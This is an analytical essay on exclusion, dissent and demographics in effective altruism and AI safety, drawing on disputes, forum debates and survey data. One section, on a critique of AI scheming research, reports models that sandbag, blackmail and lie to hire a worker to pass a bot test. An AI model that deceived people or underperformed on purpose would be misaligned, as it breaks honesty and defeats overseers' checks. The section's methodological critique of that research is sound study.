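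Cremer largely agreed that Open Philanthropy would behave well. Her own dealings with its staff suggested this, and the senior scholars had given her no convincing reason to think otherwise. But those scholars had influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding, and they acted on their belief that critics would be punished. A supervisor who expects a funder to punish critics will discourage them first, even if the funder would never do so. The critic then has no decision to appeal, which makes this a clear example of informal exclusion. Public assurances from funders may help, though they don't reach every private conversation. In a later, separate dispute, someone whose decisions affected Open Philanthropy's grants accepted that those decisions had in practice had a chilling effect, but said this had not been the aim.

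Only one side has publicly described what happened in private. Cremer withheld the senior scholars' names to protect them, so none of them has given another version, and "tried to prevent" publication could mean anything from a threat to blunt advice. Her observation that reviewers reacted worse the more they identified with EA is an impression from about 20 people. The reviewers who identified most with EA may also have known the criticised literature best and noticed more mistakes.

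Some readers thought the paper was weak. One commenter complained that it covered too much, asserted things it should have argued for, and ignored the difficulty of representing future generations in a democracy. The commenter was also surprised that no reviewer had explained the case for differential technological development, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Cremer thought the field applied unequal standards, because it had adopted this strategy with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it, yet demanded extraordinary proof from anyone arguing for democracy.

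The paper could have had serious faults and still have been judged more strictly than a more orthodox one. Comparing reviewers' reactions to equally good papers with opposite conclusions would test for this. Michael Mahoney (1977) did this with 75 reviewers for a psychology journal, and they judged the same methods more harshly when the results contradicted their own outlook. Some bias against unwelcome conclusions is therefore normal in academic research, but nobody has measured whether it is stronger in research on existential risk.

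The commenters also disagreed about when refusing money amounts to exclusion. One thought funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of harmful and mistaken arguments. Others found this alarming and wanted bad ideas to be answered rather than suppressed. When someone said that an animal charity can reasonably prefer applicants who care about animals, another commenter replied that a funder may start by requiring applicants to agree that animals matter and gradually come to favour those who share its views on how to help them. One protection would be to commit the money before anyone knows what the research will conclude.

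### A contest for criticism

In 2022 the EA Forum hosted a contest for criticism of effective altruism. It drew 341 entries, and the judges divided $120,000 among 31 of them. The top prizes went to a review of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness modelling and a review of an influential forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. Both were demanding work on methods the movement already used.

Another entry warned about conflicts of interest and the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, and the entry won no prize. A related comment giving reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried received many downvotes, and its author later removed it. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed about six weeks after the judges announced the winners.

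The entry's failure to win a prize is weak evidence of hostility, because 310 entries won nothing. The pseudonym is more informative, because it shows that at least one person thought it unsafe to sign a piece about the movement's donors, even when prizes were offered for criticism.

Paying for criticism also doesn't commit anyone to act on it. Cremer says that she met MacAskill to discuss a list of reforms, then emailed more concrete steps and offered to help, but that he and his team showed no interest in following up. In the forum post *If EA community building could be net negative what follows*, another insider is surprised that her proposals got so little public discussion after FTX collapsed. The insider considers many of them obviously worth doing, including protection for whistleblowers, but concedes that democratic control of funding would be harder to arrange. Declining a proposal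 is not exclusion, but people who spend months on criticism and hear nothing back have less reason to offer more.

### Anonymous critics

The anonymous critique of January 2023 was more than 20,000 words long. Most of its contributors worked on existential risk, and they had written most of it before FTX collapsed. They said they were anonymous because they could lose their careers, their access to EA spaces and any future funding if they criticized openly.

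The contributors accepted that funders were sincere in saying they welcomed disagreement, but gave several reasons for not relying on that assurance. They saw few deep critiques receive money, and grantmakers seemed to have similar backgrounds and opinions. They had also repeatedly seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the people doing it were not value-aligned enough, and wondered what grantmakers said in private. They reported that some critics had learned to raise objections as naive questions to avoid being labelled overconfident.

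One of the group's main examples was the treatment of Cremer and Kemp, so the two cases are not independent evidence. When asked for more examples of suppressed work, the group replied that there would naturally be few, because a chilling effect stops people from publishing. The former CEA employee took the lack of examples as a sign that little was wrong. A chilling effect would reduce the number of examples, but so would an absence of suppression, so the lack of examples supports neither side. A better test would compare the later grants and jobs of researchers who had published deep criticism under their own names with those of similar researchers who had not.

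The critique was well received on the forum, judging by its score of 261 points, although its authors had asked people to vote on whether it was useful, not on whether they agreed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied. Another commenter found his reply empty and rewrote it as a series of insincere brush-offs. The commenter objected that powerful people ask critics to do unpaid work on detailed proposals and then ignore the results. The moderators banned the commenter for a month for attributing insulting statements to someone who hadn't made them.

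The commenter was banned for their conduct, but their idea outlasted the ban. They had borrowed the term "interpretive labour" for the effort that people without power spend working out what powerful people think. Months later, another member, who could see a case for the ban, wrote that they still found the term useful. Even so, rules about tone can burden critics more than defenders, because people who are content with how things are seldom have a reason to be angry.

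### The 2023 statement on pluralism

In May 2023, FHI and CSER, the centres where Cremer and Kemp had worked, held a workshop for researchers. Gideon Futerman of Oxford then wrote the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023). Its 17 other signatories included a senior researcher at FHI and the director of Stanford's existential-risk programme.

The signatories argued that evidence about existential risk is so sparse that several sets of starting assumptions may be equally reasonable, so the field should pursue several at once. They added that disagreement can produce ideas nobody would have reached alone, that reducing risk needs broad political coalitions, and that nobody can be sure which ethical theory is right. They wanted more work from anthropology, archaeology, political science and peace studies, and more people from outside the United States and northern Europe.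 They also wanted a wider group, rather than a few funders, to decide which approaches get support. They admitted that this would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder for the field to agree on priorities.

One reader found the statement too vague to assess and asked for a list of neglected approaches and a list of those that deserve their neglect. Another said that appeals for diversity on the forum had really been appeals to fold EA into left-wing movements. This reader argued that if differences were a strength, the signatories should also want more Trump supporters and homophobes. Futerman called the accusation of hidden motives disrespectful and false. He pointed to the range of people who had signed and said the aim was a field in which EA would be one participant among several.

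A commenter familiar with CSER said that the centre was meant to support many unorthodox approaches, but outsiders associated it with one because that approach's supporters were louder and more activist. Quieter alternatives then struggled for space inside the centre too. Futerman conceded the problem, admitted that he was loud himself, and hoped that spreading funding decisions among more people would help. That would stop a single funder from deciding which approaches succeed, but assertive people could still dominate the committees that replaced it. A pluralist field would need to reserve money or speaking time for views without energetic advocates, and someone would still have to decide which views deserved it.

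### Dissent inside an organisation

Bliss (2024), in *Existential Advocacy*, published in the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*, found much more open disagreement among people working on existential risk than these disputes would suggest. Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, studied lawyers and other legal advocates in the field over three years. He interviewed 53 people, attended more than twenty conferences and workshops, and observed 59 online meetings at one organisation, the Legal Priorities Project, over five months in 2021 and 2022.

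Bliss calls one of the habits he found there "supportive dissent". Staff regularly asked for a round of counterarguments, and praised colleagues for reasoning well whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. They debated whether existential risk mattered at all. One researcher, hired to advance longtermism, thought the job included finding evidence against it. Bliss wrote in his notes that this willingness to question assumptions went far beyond what he was used to in academia.

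The other habit is an "epistemic identity", meaning people felt attached to a way of reasoning rather than to a group or set of conclusions. Even full-time staff hesitated to call themselves effective altruists or longtermists, because they thought a strong group identity would push people to conform and to favor insiders. Bliss had expected to hear contempt for people with other priorities but rarely did.

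Bliss's study is good evidence that dissent can be routine in at least one part of the field, but it is less informative about exclusion, because the people he interviewed already worked in the field or had a fellowship or affiliation there. Bliss also became a participant. He broadly agrees that existential risk matters, he took part in strategic discussions, and he warns that his good relations with the staff probably influenced his interpretation. One interviewee worried that such a kind culture could make people reluctant to object.

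A shared way of reasoning can also become a test of membership. Experiments have found that people favour those who are similar to them even when they are not divided into groups, so people who refuse the label "effective altruist" may still favour candidates who estimate probabilities as they do.

The study and Cremer's account can both be accurate, because dissent within the same field may be easy in private but risky in public. A colleague who questions longtermism in a staff meeting doesn't threaten anyone's salary, but the senior scholars in Cremer's account thought that a published attack on the outlook of the field's main funders might.

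### Other disciplines

Lawyers entered the field partly by adopting its methods. The advocates whom Bliss studied begin by comparing all possible causes for importance, neglect and tractability, whereas most lawyers tend to start from a client or a cause they already care about. Entry may be harder for people from a discipline with its own standards of evidence. Anthropologists, for instance, learn from studying a few cases closely, and the signatories of the pluralism statement disagreed among themselves about how far individual cases count as evidence.

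A course in Nairobi could show either openness or conformity. A member of the Legal Priorities Project taught about sixty law students there for eleven weeks. Some at first found longtermism "almost ridiculous" beside poverty and corruption, but in a survey at the end they rated people in the far future as the group deserving most concern. They may have found the arguments convincing, or they may have learned which answer their teacher hoped for, since the teacher ran the survey. Bliss doesn't report what the organisation learned from the students' first reaction.

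Relations between AI safety and AI ethics are worse, with hostility on both sides. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe safety researchers who dismiss ethics as irrelevant to humanity's long-term future, and critics who attribute malign intent to the founders of AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think such attacks are harmful because they expose newcomers to animosity where they expected intellectual disagreement, and crowd out people with mixed or uncertain views.

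They prefer "critical bridging", which means stating the disagreements openly and collaborating where problems overlap. They found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. A safety researcher and an ethicist who both need access to a company's model could ask for it together even if they disagree about extinction risk. This seems more achievable than asking the two fields to share a worldview. But it doesn't address who sets priorities when the problems don't overlap, which is the source of most of the resentment.

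### The public

The public's complaint is that a small group is making choices on behalf of people who never hear about the debate, rather than that anyone has lost a job or an invitation. An April 2026 Transformer article on the need for "normies" argued that AI safety had excluded the public by design. For years its researchers preferred long blog posts and private meetings with executives and policymakers, partly because they feared that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence. That fear had some basis, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a bestseller and helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

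Some insiders share the complaint. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about two years earlier, the most common criticisms of the community were that it was too insular and its arguments were too theoretical. One respondent, Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said outsiders struggle to tell whether the community is acting on its stated motives or deliberately pursuing power when both lead to the same behaviour.

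The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement. He told Transformer that a coalition covering everybody's worries about AI would eventually drop existential risk, and that policies that attract mass support, such as bans on new data centres, are often bad. In his view, the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run movement could waste both. He acknowledged the wide gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and said he had no solution.

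Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, replied to Leicht that Congress will regulate AI in any case, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. One poll found that existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI, and both could cite it. Leicht could argue that a popular movement would therefore neglect existential risk, and McCoy that efforts to address it will make no progress without allies who care more about jobs or children.

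Leicht's argument is tactical and doesn't answer the democratic objection that Cremer and Kemp raised. People who may bear a risk have a claim to be heard even if consulting them makes good policy harder to pass. Governments could consult them without a mass movement by putting questions about acceptable risk to randomly chosen panels of citizens who first hear from experts. This would also narrow the gap in understanding that worries Leicht.

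The article also suggests that a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026 may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition. This is speculation about one man. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on the chat server of PauseAI, a public campaign group, so he already had an organised outlet for his fears.

By then, parts of the field had changed course. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had long treated persuading the public as a distraction, but they were now campaigning openly. In February they met Senator Bernie Sanders.

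### From closure to error

Critics often say that exclusion endangers everyone, because a closed group will get important things wrong. Cremer's case against value alignment was an early version of this argument. It holds only if similar people overlook the same mistakes, and anyone who does notice one stays quiet or has no effect.

Shared blind spots can lead a whole group of reviewers to miss the same flaw. Suppose that five insiders review a report with a serious flaw, and there is a 30% chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot they all share, where none of them can see it. Otherwise, each has a 50% chance of spotting it, independently of the others. The chance that everyone misses it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5⁵, or about 32%. Adding an outsider without the blind spot would lower this chance, because they could catch a flaw that none of the insiders can see.

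| Reviewers | Chance that all of them miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| Five insiders | 32% |
| Ten insiders | 30% |
| Four insiders and an outsider who is equally able | 17% |
| Four insiders and an outsider who spots only one flaw in five | 28% |

In the example, replacing one insider with a much less able outsider helps more than doubling the number of insiders, which barely helps. The example leaves out the time insiders spend answering mistaken objections, which may be considerable if the outsider doesn't know the subject. Inviting outsiders also achieves little unless they speak up and somebody listens, and the example assumes that both happen.

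### Research on AI scheming as a test

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2025), examines research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people didn't intend it to have. A small set of overlapping authors had written most of these papers. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes them as part of a tight-knit community that expects superhuman AI soon, and warns of bias and groupthink.

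They compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers who had raised apes like children collected impressive anecdotes but didn't check how often the animals produced nonsense. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

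Summerfield and colleagues find four similar faults in the scheming literature:

- **Anecdotes.** A widely repeated story holds that GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to get help with a test designed to block bots. A researcher had suggested the website, and also operated the browser.
- **Missing controls.** In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed or trained models to do badly. The results may show only that models follow instructions.
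- **Unclear theory.** A model that wavers between two conflicting orders seems sinister if one order is to shut down. It would seem harmless if the orders concerned which dessert to recommend.
- **Exaggerated language.** Papers describe models as "pretending" or "willing" to do harm, which assumes that they have beliefs and intentions.

A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and mostly accepted its first three points. The researcher added that the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. They are necessary for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave, but a single failure is enough to refute a company's claim that its model always follows the rules. The researcher also objected to the suggestion that a study of blackmail by AI models had hidden its artificial set-up in an appendix, because the published discussion had made this prominent.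 The researcher rejected the criticism of the papers' language, arguing that words such as "believes" make the papers understandable and accurately describe the character a model is playing.

The case supports the argument from closure better on faulty methods than on false conclusions. The faults are well established, since someone responsible for part of the research agreed that its methods needed improvement. But Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that AI scheming is impossible or even unlikely, and they were writing in July 2025 about models that companies have since replaced.

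They also don't show that closeness among researchers caused the faults. The field was new and moving fast, and as far as they could tell, none of the main papers had yet been peer reviewed. Either of these could lead to weak controls even among researchers who didn't know each other. They note that selective reporting also affects research on AI's social harms, and a different community does much of that work.

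People close to the subject made the corrections in both cases, which counts against a simple version of the argument. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the AI safety field, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included papers from it in their safety sample. Terrace began as an enthusiast who hoped to take Nim to Africa as an interpreter. These insiders found the faults once they looked at complete records or asked what else could explain the results. Familiarity may have helped them, though they might have looked sooner if more sceptics had been around.

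It is unclear how often alignment researchers check each other's results. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie coded ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is tiny, Navaie coded it alone, and he had no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers. New papers also usually can't cite replications of their own claims, because nobody has had time to do them. It would be more useful to count how many important safety results other teams had tried to reproduce within two years.

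### Shown and conjectured harms

The direct evidence of harm mainly concerns critics and their readers. Cremer and Kemp reported losing friendships and collaborations. The contributors to the 2023 critique were anonymous, so they gave up any credit for it, and readers can't check the experiences they describe. Larger claims, such as that exclusion has distorted the movement's priorities or weakened AI policy, depend on guesses about what a more open community would have done.

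The collapse of FTX is weak evidence that exclusion caused a larger harm, because a diverse and well-informed set of investors also failed to foresee it. The anonymous critics saw a group blind spot, quoting the economist Tyler Cowen's observation that hardly anyone at the FTX Future Fund had foreseen the threat to the fund's own existence. But Sequoia Capital and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan also lost money on FTX, and both had professional staff to vet investments and no need of the movement's approval.

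The contest entry about conflicts of interest doesn't settle the matter either, because it warned of political and ethical risks in depending on such donors and didn't detect a fraud. If the movement had acted on the warning, it might have relied less on Bankman-Fried's money and suffered less when the money vanished, but his customers would still have lost their money.

*TIME* reported in March 2023 that, starting in 2018, people who had worked with Bankman-Fried warned some of the movement's leaders about his conduct. The movement's uniformity had not stopped these members from noticing a problem. The failure was that leaders heard the warnings and continued to work with him. Recruiting more outsiders would not have fixed that, but it might have helped to have a board with the power to investigate a major donor and a duty to tell the person who complained what it had found.

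## Who feels excluded, by survey and interview

Most people who feel out of place in a community never write about it, so forum posts and published disputes can't show how common the feeling is. Surveys reach many more people, but the large surveys of effective altruism mostly measure members' satisfaction rather than whether they have felt excluded, and they include few people who have left.

### Who takes part

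The newest detailed demographic figures for EA come from the 2024 EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities ran and 2,078 people answered.

| Characteristic | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Men | 68.8% |
| Women | 26.3% |
| Non-binary or self-described | 4.9% |
| White | 75% |
| Asian | 10.3% |
| Living in the United States | 34.4% |
| Living in the United Kingdom | 13.5% |
| Living elsewhere in Europe | 32% |
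| Living in the rest of the world | 20% |

Women's share of respondents has fallen slightly from 29.3% in 2022, and the white share has fallen from 83.4% in 2018. Only about 7% of respondents lived in low- or middle-income countries, and about half of those were in Brazil, China, India or the Philippines. Nobody knows the true make-up of the movement, and Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged members are less likely to respond.

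The published results contain no measure of class. One reader asked for questions about income and financial security, because advice to take a risky job or give away a large part of one's salary means something different to a person with savings. The nearest substitute is education. Almost 30% of the 1,652 people who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 25. This is a poor guide to class because it doesn't distinguish a scholarship student at Oxford from a banker's child there, and because EA has recruited heavily at such universities.

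AI safety has no survey of comparable size. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covered about 125 alignment researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) covered 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics. Of these, 47.3% were in North America and 44.1% in Europe, and about two thirds had a doctorate or were working towards one. The team recruited mainly from attendees of one academic conference, so self-taught researchers are probably underrepresented.

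*Whose Safety?* found that of 2,182 safety papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, eight mentioned race in their titles or abstracts and none named Black communities. This is evidence about what the field studies, but it doesn't show who wrote the papers. A Black researcher who studies how language models store facts would have no reason to mention race in an abstract.

Under-representation doesn't by itself show exclusion, because a group's share depends on who hears about a community, who likes its ideas, who gets in and who stays. If a movement attracted 26 women for every 74 men and treated them all alike, about a quarter of its members in a survey would be women. The figure would be almost the same for a movement that attracted equal numbers, kept all the men and drove away two thirds of the women.

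In the EA Survey, the share of women is higher among people who joined EA recently than among people who joined long ago. This may be because EA has become better at recruiting women, or because women leave sooner than men.

### How satisfied members are

Respondents to the 2024 survey rated their satisfaction with the EA community at 7.11 out of 10 on average, and about 47% gave it 8 or more. The average was 7.26 in 2020 and 7.16 in 2022, so it has hardly changed.

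| Groups compared | Mean satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Men / everyone else | 7.24 / 6.88 |
| White / non-white | 7.13 / 7.22 |
| Highly engaged / less engaged | 7.33 / 6.83 |
| First involved in 2024 / before 2010 | 7.55 / 6.25 |

The gender and engagement differences are statistically significant, and both remained after the researchers controlled for other characteristics. The ethnic difference is not statistically significant. The gender gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the two groups' scores overlap almost completely. The engagement gap could arise because less engaged people feel less welcome, or because people who like the community less choose to engage less.

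When asked whether they would feel comfortable bringing a friend to EA spaces, 70% of respondents answered above the midpoint. This question comes closer to measuring how welcoming the community seems, although respondents may have pictured a friend who would fit in. When asked how comfortable they felt telling others about their own involvement, 53% answered above the midpoint. Embarrassment about the movement's scandals could lower that figure even if nobody felt excluded.

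Members can also be satisfied with the community and still be excluded. A member might enjoy the company but never hear about a job, or feel like an outsider but rate the community at 7 because its charities save lives. People can also feel inadequate without anyone having treated them badly. In the 2020 EA Survey, elitism was one of the most common answers to a question about what people disliked. The researchers later reread the comments in a related category, "high standards", and found that three quarters were not about other members' attitudes. Many of these respondents said nobody looked down on them, but they felt bad because everyone else was so talented.

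### Why some members are dissatisfied

In a smaller survey of community health, run from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024, Rethink Priorities asked people why they were dissatisfied. The 398 respondents gave an average satisfaction of 6.77, compared with 6.99 in a similar survey soon after FTX collapsed. Of the 398, 304 wrote down reasons, which the researchers sorted into categories.

| Reason | Share of the 304 who called it very important |
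|---|---|
| How the movement ranks causes | 22% |
| Leadership | 20% |
| Justice, equity, inclusion and diversity | 19% |
| Scandals | 18% |
| Too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism | 16% |

Diversity was the most common reason when the researchers also counted reasons people considered less important. Of the 304, 38% mentioned it, or about 29% of everyone who took the survey. The category includes complaints of racism and sexism, wishes for members from more countries and age groups, and a few objections that EA pays too much attention to diversity. People can be bothered by the movement's make-up without feeling excluded themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how many feel excluded.

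The results also depended on how people reached the survey. Those who followed a link in an email to earlier respondents were more satisfied and less likely to mention diversity than the others, most of whom came from a forum post that also advertised a survey about harassment.

Some respondents to this survey could be matched to the earlier one, which allows a rare check on their memories. In late 2022, they had rated their satisfaction at 7.4 on average. A year later, they recalled it as 6.9. They may have remembered the period as worse than it had felt, or they may have been thinking of the following weeks, when more had come out about FTX. Accounts of exclusion written years after the event could also misstate how people felt at the time, in either direction.

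### People who leave before the survey

Survivorship bias is the error that results from studying only the people who remain. In an invented community of ten members, it can raise the average satisfaction and also hide a difference between groups:

| Group | Scores at first | Mean at first | Mean after the two unhappiest leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| White members | 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Non-white members | 8, 7, 3, 2 | 5 | 7.5 |
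| Everyone | All ten | 6.5 | 7.5 |

The average has risen by a point, although nobody has become happier. A researcher who surveys the group after the two departures will also find no ethnic gap, even though half of the non-white members were miserable enough to leave. The similar scores of white and non-white respondents in the real survey are therefore reassuring only about people who stayed.

In the survey, the people who joined earliest are the least satisfied. If unhappy members had steadily dropped out, the earliest joiners should be the most satisfied, because only the contented ones would be left. Members may grow disenchanted over time, or the early ones may always have been harder to please. Some unhappy people could still be leaving, but not enough to reverse the pattern, and there is no evidence that the survey misses a large number of them.

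Rethink Priorities has partly tested whether some groups drop out of its surveys faster than others by looking for the same individuals in the 2022 and 2024 data. The number of respondents fell by about 40% between those years, and one reader suspected that left-wing members had quit over the scandals. But left-wing respondents were not much more likely to drop out than others. The researchers could not find 77% of them in the 2024 data, compared with 73% of the centre-left and 74% of the centre. Among those on the left who answered both times, 27% now called themselves centre-left, so changes of opinion explain much of the shift away from the left. The same method could compare women with men, but it can't distinguish people who left EA from people who stayed but didn't answer the survey.

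A cohort survey would avoid most of the bias if it enrolled everyone who applied to an introductory course, a conference or a training programme such as MATS, including those who were rejected. Researchers would question the same people every year for several years and pay them for answering, even if they were no longer involved. They should ask about feelings and also about specific events, such as whether anyone had told them about a vacancy, replied to their messages or introduced them to a colleague.

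Asking applicants in another competitive field, such as public policy, the same questions would show whether newcomers to EA fare worse than newcomers elsewhere. The survey would still miss people who were put off before they applied to anything. A one-off survey of leavers would be cheaper, but it couldn't compare them with similar people who stayed.

### Gender and cause preference

The quantitative evidence of exclusion is strongest for gender and cause preference. Respondents who weren't men were slightly less satisfied than men and thought it slightly less likely that they would still be involved in three years, averaging 5.41 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.58 for men. The survey doesn't explain either gap. In 2020, respondents who weren't men were also more likely to name personal contacts and local groups as major influences on their ability to do good. If they do rely more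 on these connections, being shut out of them would do them more harm.

In the study by Bo and colleagues, a woman in a highly theoretical research group described avoiding experiments with human participants because she feared colleagues would think she was there only to do "'woman' research". She had a place in the group but feared losing standing in it if she chose the wrong method, a pressure that a satisfaction score can't capture. This single account doesn't show how often women in AI safety feel the same way.

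Satisfaction with the community varies more clearly with cause preference. In the 2024 survey, people who gave a higher priority to AI risk or to building the EA movement tended to be more satisfied. For climate change and mental health, the trend was flat or slightly negative, and people who gave global health the highest priority were less satisfied than those who gave it a middling one. These differences can't be explained by some people giving low marks to everything, because that would make satisfaction appear to rise with support for any cause.

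Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that global health dominated the early surveys, so some of its supporters may feel that the movement has shifted away from them. At least half of the respondents thought that every cause on the list should receive significant resources, so these supporters aren't a despised minority. Losing an argument about priorities counts as exclusion only if the person is also invited to less or no longer listened to, which the survey doesn't measure.

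### Discipline

The evidence on discipline comes mostly from people inside AI safety. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a project published by the research organisation FAR.AI, draws on interviews with 17 experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. Eight of the 17 called the field too insular, and nine objected to its reliance on long abstract arguments. The interviewer had asked only whether the community had made any big mistakes, so those eight raised insularity unprompted. Others may have agreed but not thought of it.

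The eight had different complaints. Two thought safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics, two wanted more contact with universities, two said that people trained in computing and mathematics undervalued other disciplines, and two blamed jargon. Gillian Hadfield, for example, argued that engineers tend to treat human values as a fixed list that everyone can agree on, whereas social scientists think people produce norms by dealing with each other. A field that never consulted social scientists could build the engineers' mistake into its systems. Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate, and recalled insiders complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were arriving.

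These experts mostly described how the field treats other people. The interviewer chose them partly for their varied opinions and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, was available to answer the criticism of its work. The count of eight is good evidence that well-placed insiders take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show what percentage of the field does.

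Bo and colleagues asked what stops researchers in AI safety and ethics from studying people directly, through interviews, experiments or fieldwork. Technical researchers reported working with other disciplines significantly less often than social researchers or governance specialists did. They also saw less advantage in human studies, though this depended on the problem. In the team's statistical model, technical researchers favoured human studies to investigate biased decisions, but rated them about equal to other methods for human extinction.

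The survey found bigger obstacles than prejudice. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4, respondents rated lack of time at 2.6, lack of funding at 2.3, and damage to their careers at 0.93. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another said a computational paper cost less than $1,000. A psychologist in this field might therefore struggle to do the discipline's usual work, even if every colleague admired it.

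The 17 follow-up interviews revealed more social pressure than the survey averages suggest. Several junior researchers had supervisors or institutions that discouraged human studies or saw little value in them. One doctoral student was including social questions in a thesis that still had to look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee said it was hard to find experts on the human aspects of AI even when both sides wanted to talk. The interview volunteers probably already favoured human research, as do Bo and colleagues, who all practise it. Their study supports the claim that some methods have low standing in technical AI safety, but it doesn't establish how many people have been kept out as a result.

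### Nationality, language and distance from the hubs

Most respondents lived outside the major hubs, and members who live far from the hubs are not less satisfied. Average satisfaction was 7.4 in continental Europe, compared with 7.0 in Britain and 6.9 in the United States, partly because British and American members have been involved for longer. Distance seems to matter more for involvement. Among British respondents, 41% were highly engaged, compared with 25% of those outside Europe and the United States. No survey has measured whether distance also keeps people from getting jobs and grants, so that claim still rests on accounts like the one by the newcomer in Bangalore.

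The most detailed evidence on nationality comes from Yi-Yang's *Non-Western EAs’ perception of cross cultural interactions they had with Western EAs*. Yi-Yang, a member from South-East Asia, interviewed people who had spent most of their lives outside the West, and published the accounts of 21 of them. Nineteen said their dealings with Westerners in EA had been almost all neutral or positive. Yet 17 also described at least one bad experience, and ten described what Yi-Yang calls a subtle act of exclusion by a Western member, meaning a slight that is hard to pin down but signals that someone doesn't belong. (Yi-Yang says these counts refer to the 19 contented interviewees but works out the percentages from all 21, so the 17 could be 81% or 89%.)

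The slights interviewees described were mostly small. One felt that Westerners at conferences treated them as a source of information or someone to carry out a plan, rather than as an equal. Another visited an EA hub and found that people already had tight cliques and played games the visitor couldn't relate to. A third had a call with a grantmaker about a rejected application, and found the feedback callous and the call shorter than planned. This interviewee suspected that culture played a part but wasn't sure, and the grantmaker may have been rude to everyone.

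Of the fourteen interviewees who compared EA with other settings, five found cross-cultural contact better in EA, seven found it about the same and two found it worse. This is one of the few direct comparisons, and it counts against the idea that EA is unusually unwelcoming to non-Westerners. But most of the interviewees came from the attendance list of an EA conference, so they had already been admitted, and eight now lived in northern Europe. Someone in Lagos whose application had been rejected might answer differently. Yi-Yang also forgot to ask specifically about good experiences, which probably made the accounts more negative.

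The evidence on language comes only from personal accounts, since the published survey results don't compare native and non-native speakers. Three of the 21 interviewees found English a hard barrier, and one reported that Westerners paid less attention to people because of their accent or their English. One interviewee, who was not a native speaker, sometimes wanted to avoid members with poor English because they were a reminder of having once felt inferior. Forum commenters describe similar burdens on non-native speakers.

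### Class and the elitism poll

Evidence on class is the weakest, because even basic figures are missing. The largest collection of opinions is a June 2025 EA Forum poll, *What's your experience with elitism in EA?* Yi-Yang (2025) posted pairs of opposing statements on thirteen subjects, including hiring, funding and envy of richer members, and asked readers to click "agree" or "disagree" on each.

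Yi-Yang warned that the poll would attract active forum users and people with strong feelings about elitism, especially negative ones. Partway through the poll, a reader noted that 35 people had agreed and 56 had disagreed with what the reader called "the first question". It is unclear which statement that was, so the count can't show whether most voters thought EA was elitist.

The wording of some statements also caused problems. Julia Wise pointed out that a statement beginning "I've seen EA organisations select people who fit in" could be true of anyone who had seen it happen once, whereas Yi-Yang wanted to know whether it was a current trend. Another commenter would have voted differently on one statement's title, which was about protecting influential people, and its description, which was about punishing dissenters. The results are best treated as the opinions of people who chose to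 vote.

The comments are more useful than the votes because they describe practices that employers could change. One member had seen EA job applications with a question about how much the candidate donated, which favours people with money to spare, and had not applied for badly paid jobs that suited people with other income. Another replied that they had donated 10% of their after-tax pay while earning about $14,000 a year in the San Francisco Bay Area, and doubted that many applicants for white-collar jobs in rich countries were unable to give. A third said that people on low incomes often have debts or relatives to support and can't count on an inheritance.

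According to the same commenter, one organisation used to ask applicants instead how much they would donate if they earned $50,000, and why. That question tests generosity without favouring wealthier applicants, although it is much easier to promise a hypothetical donation than a real one.
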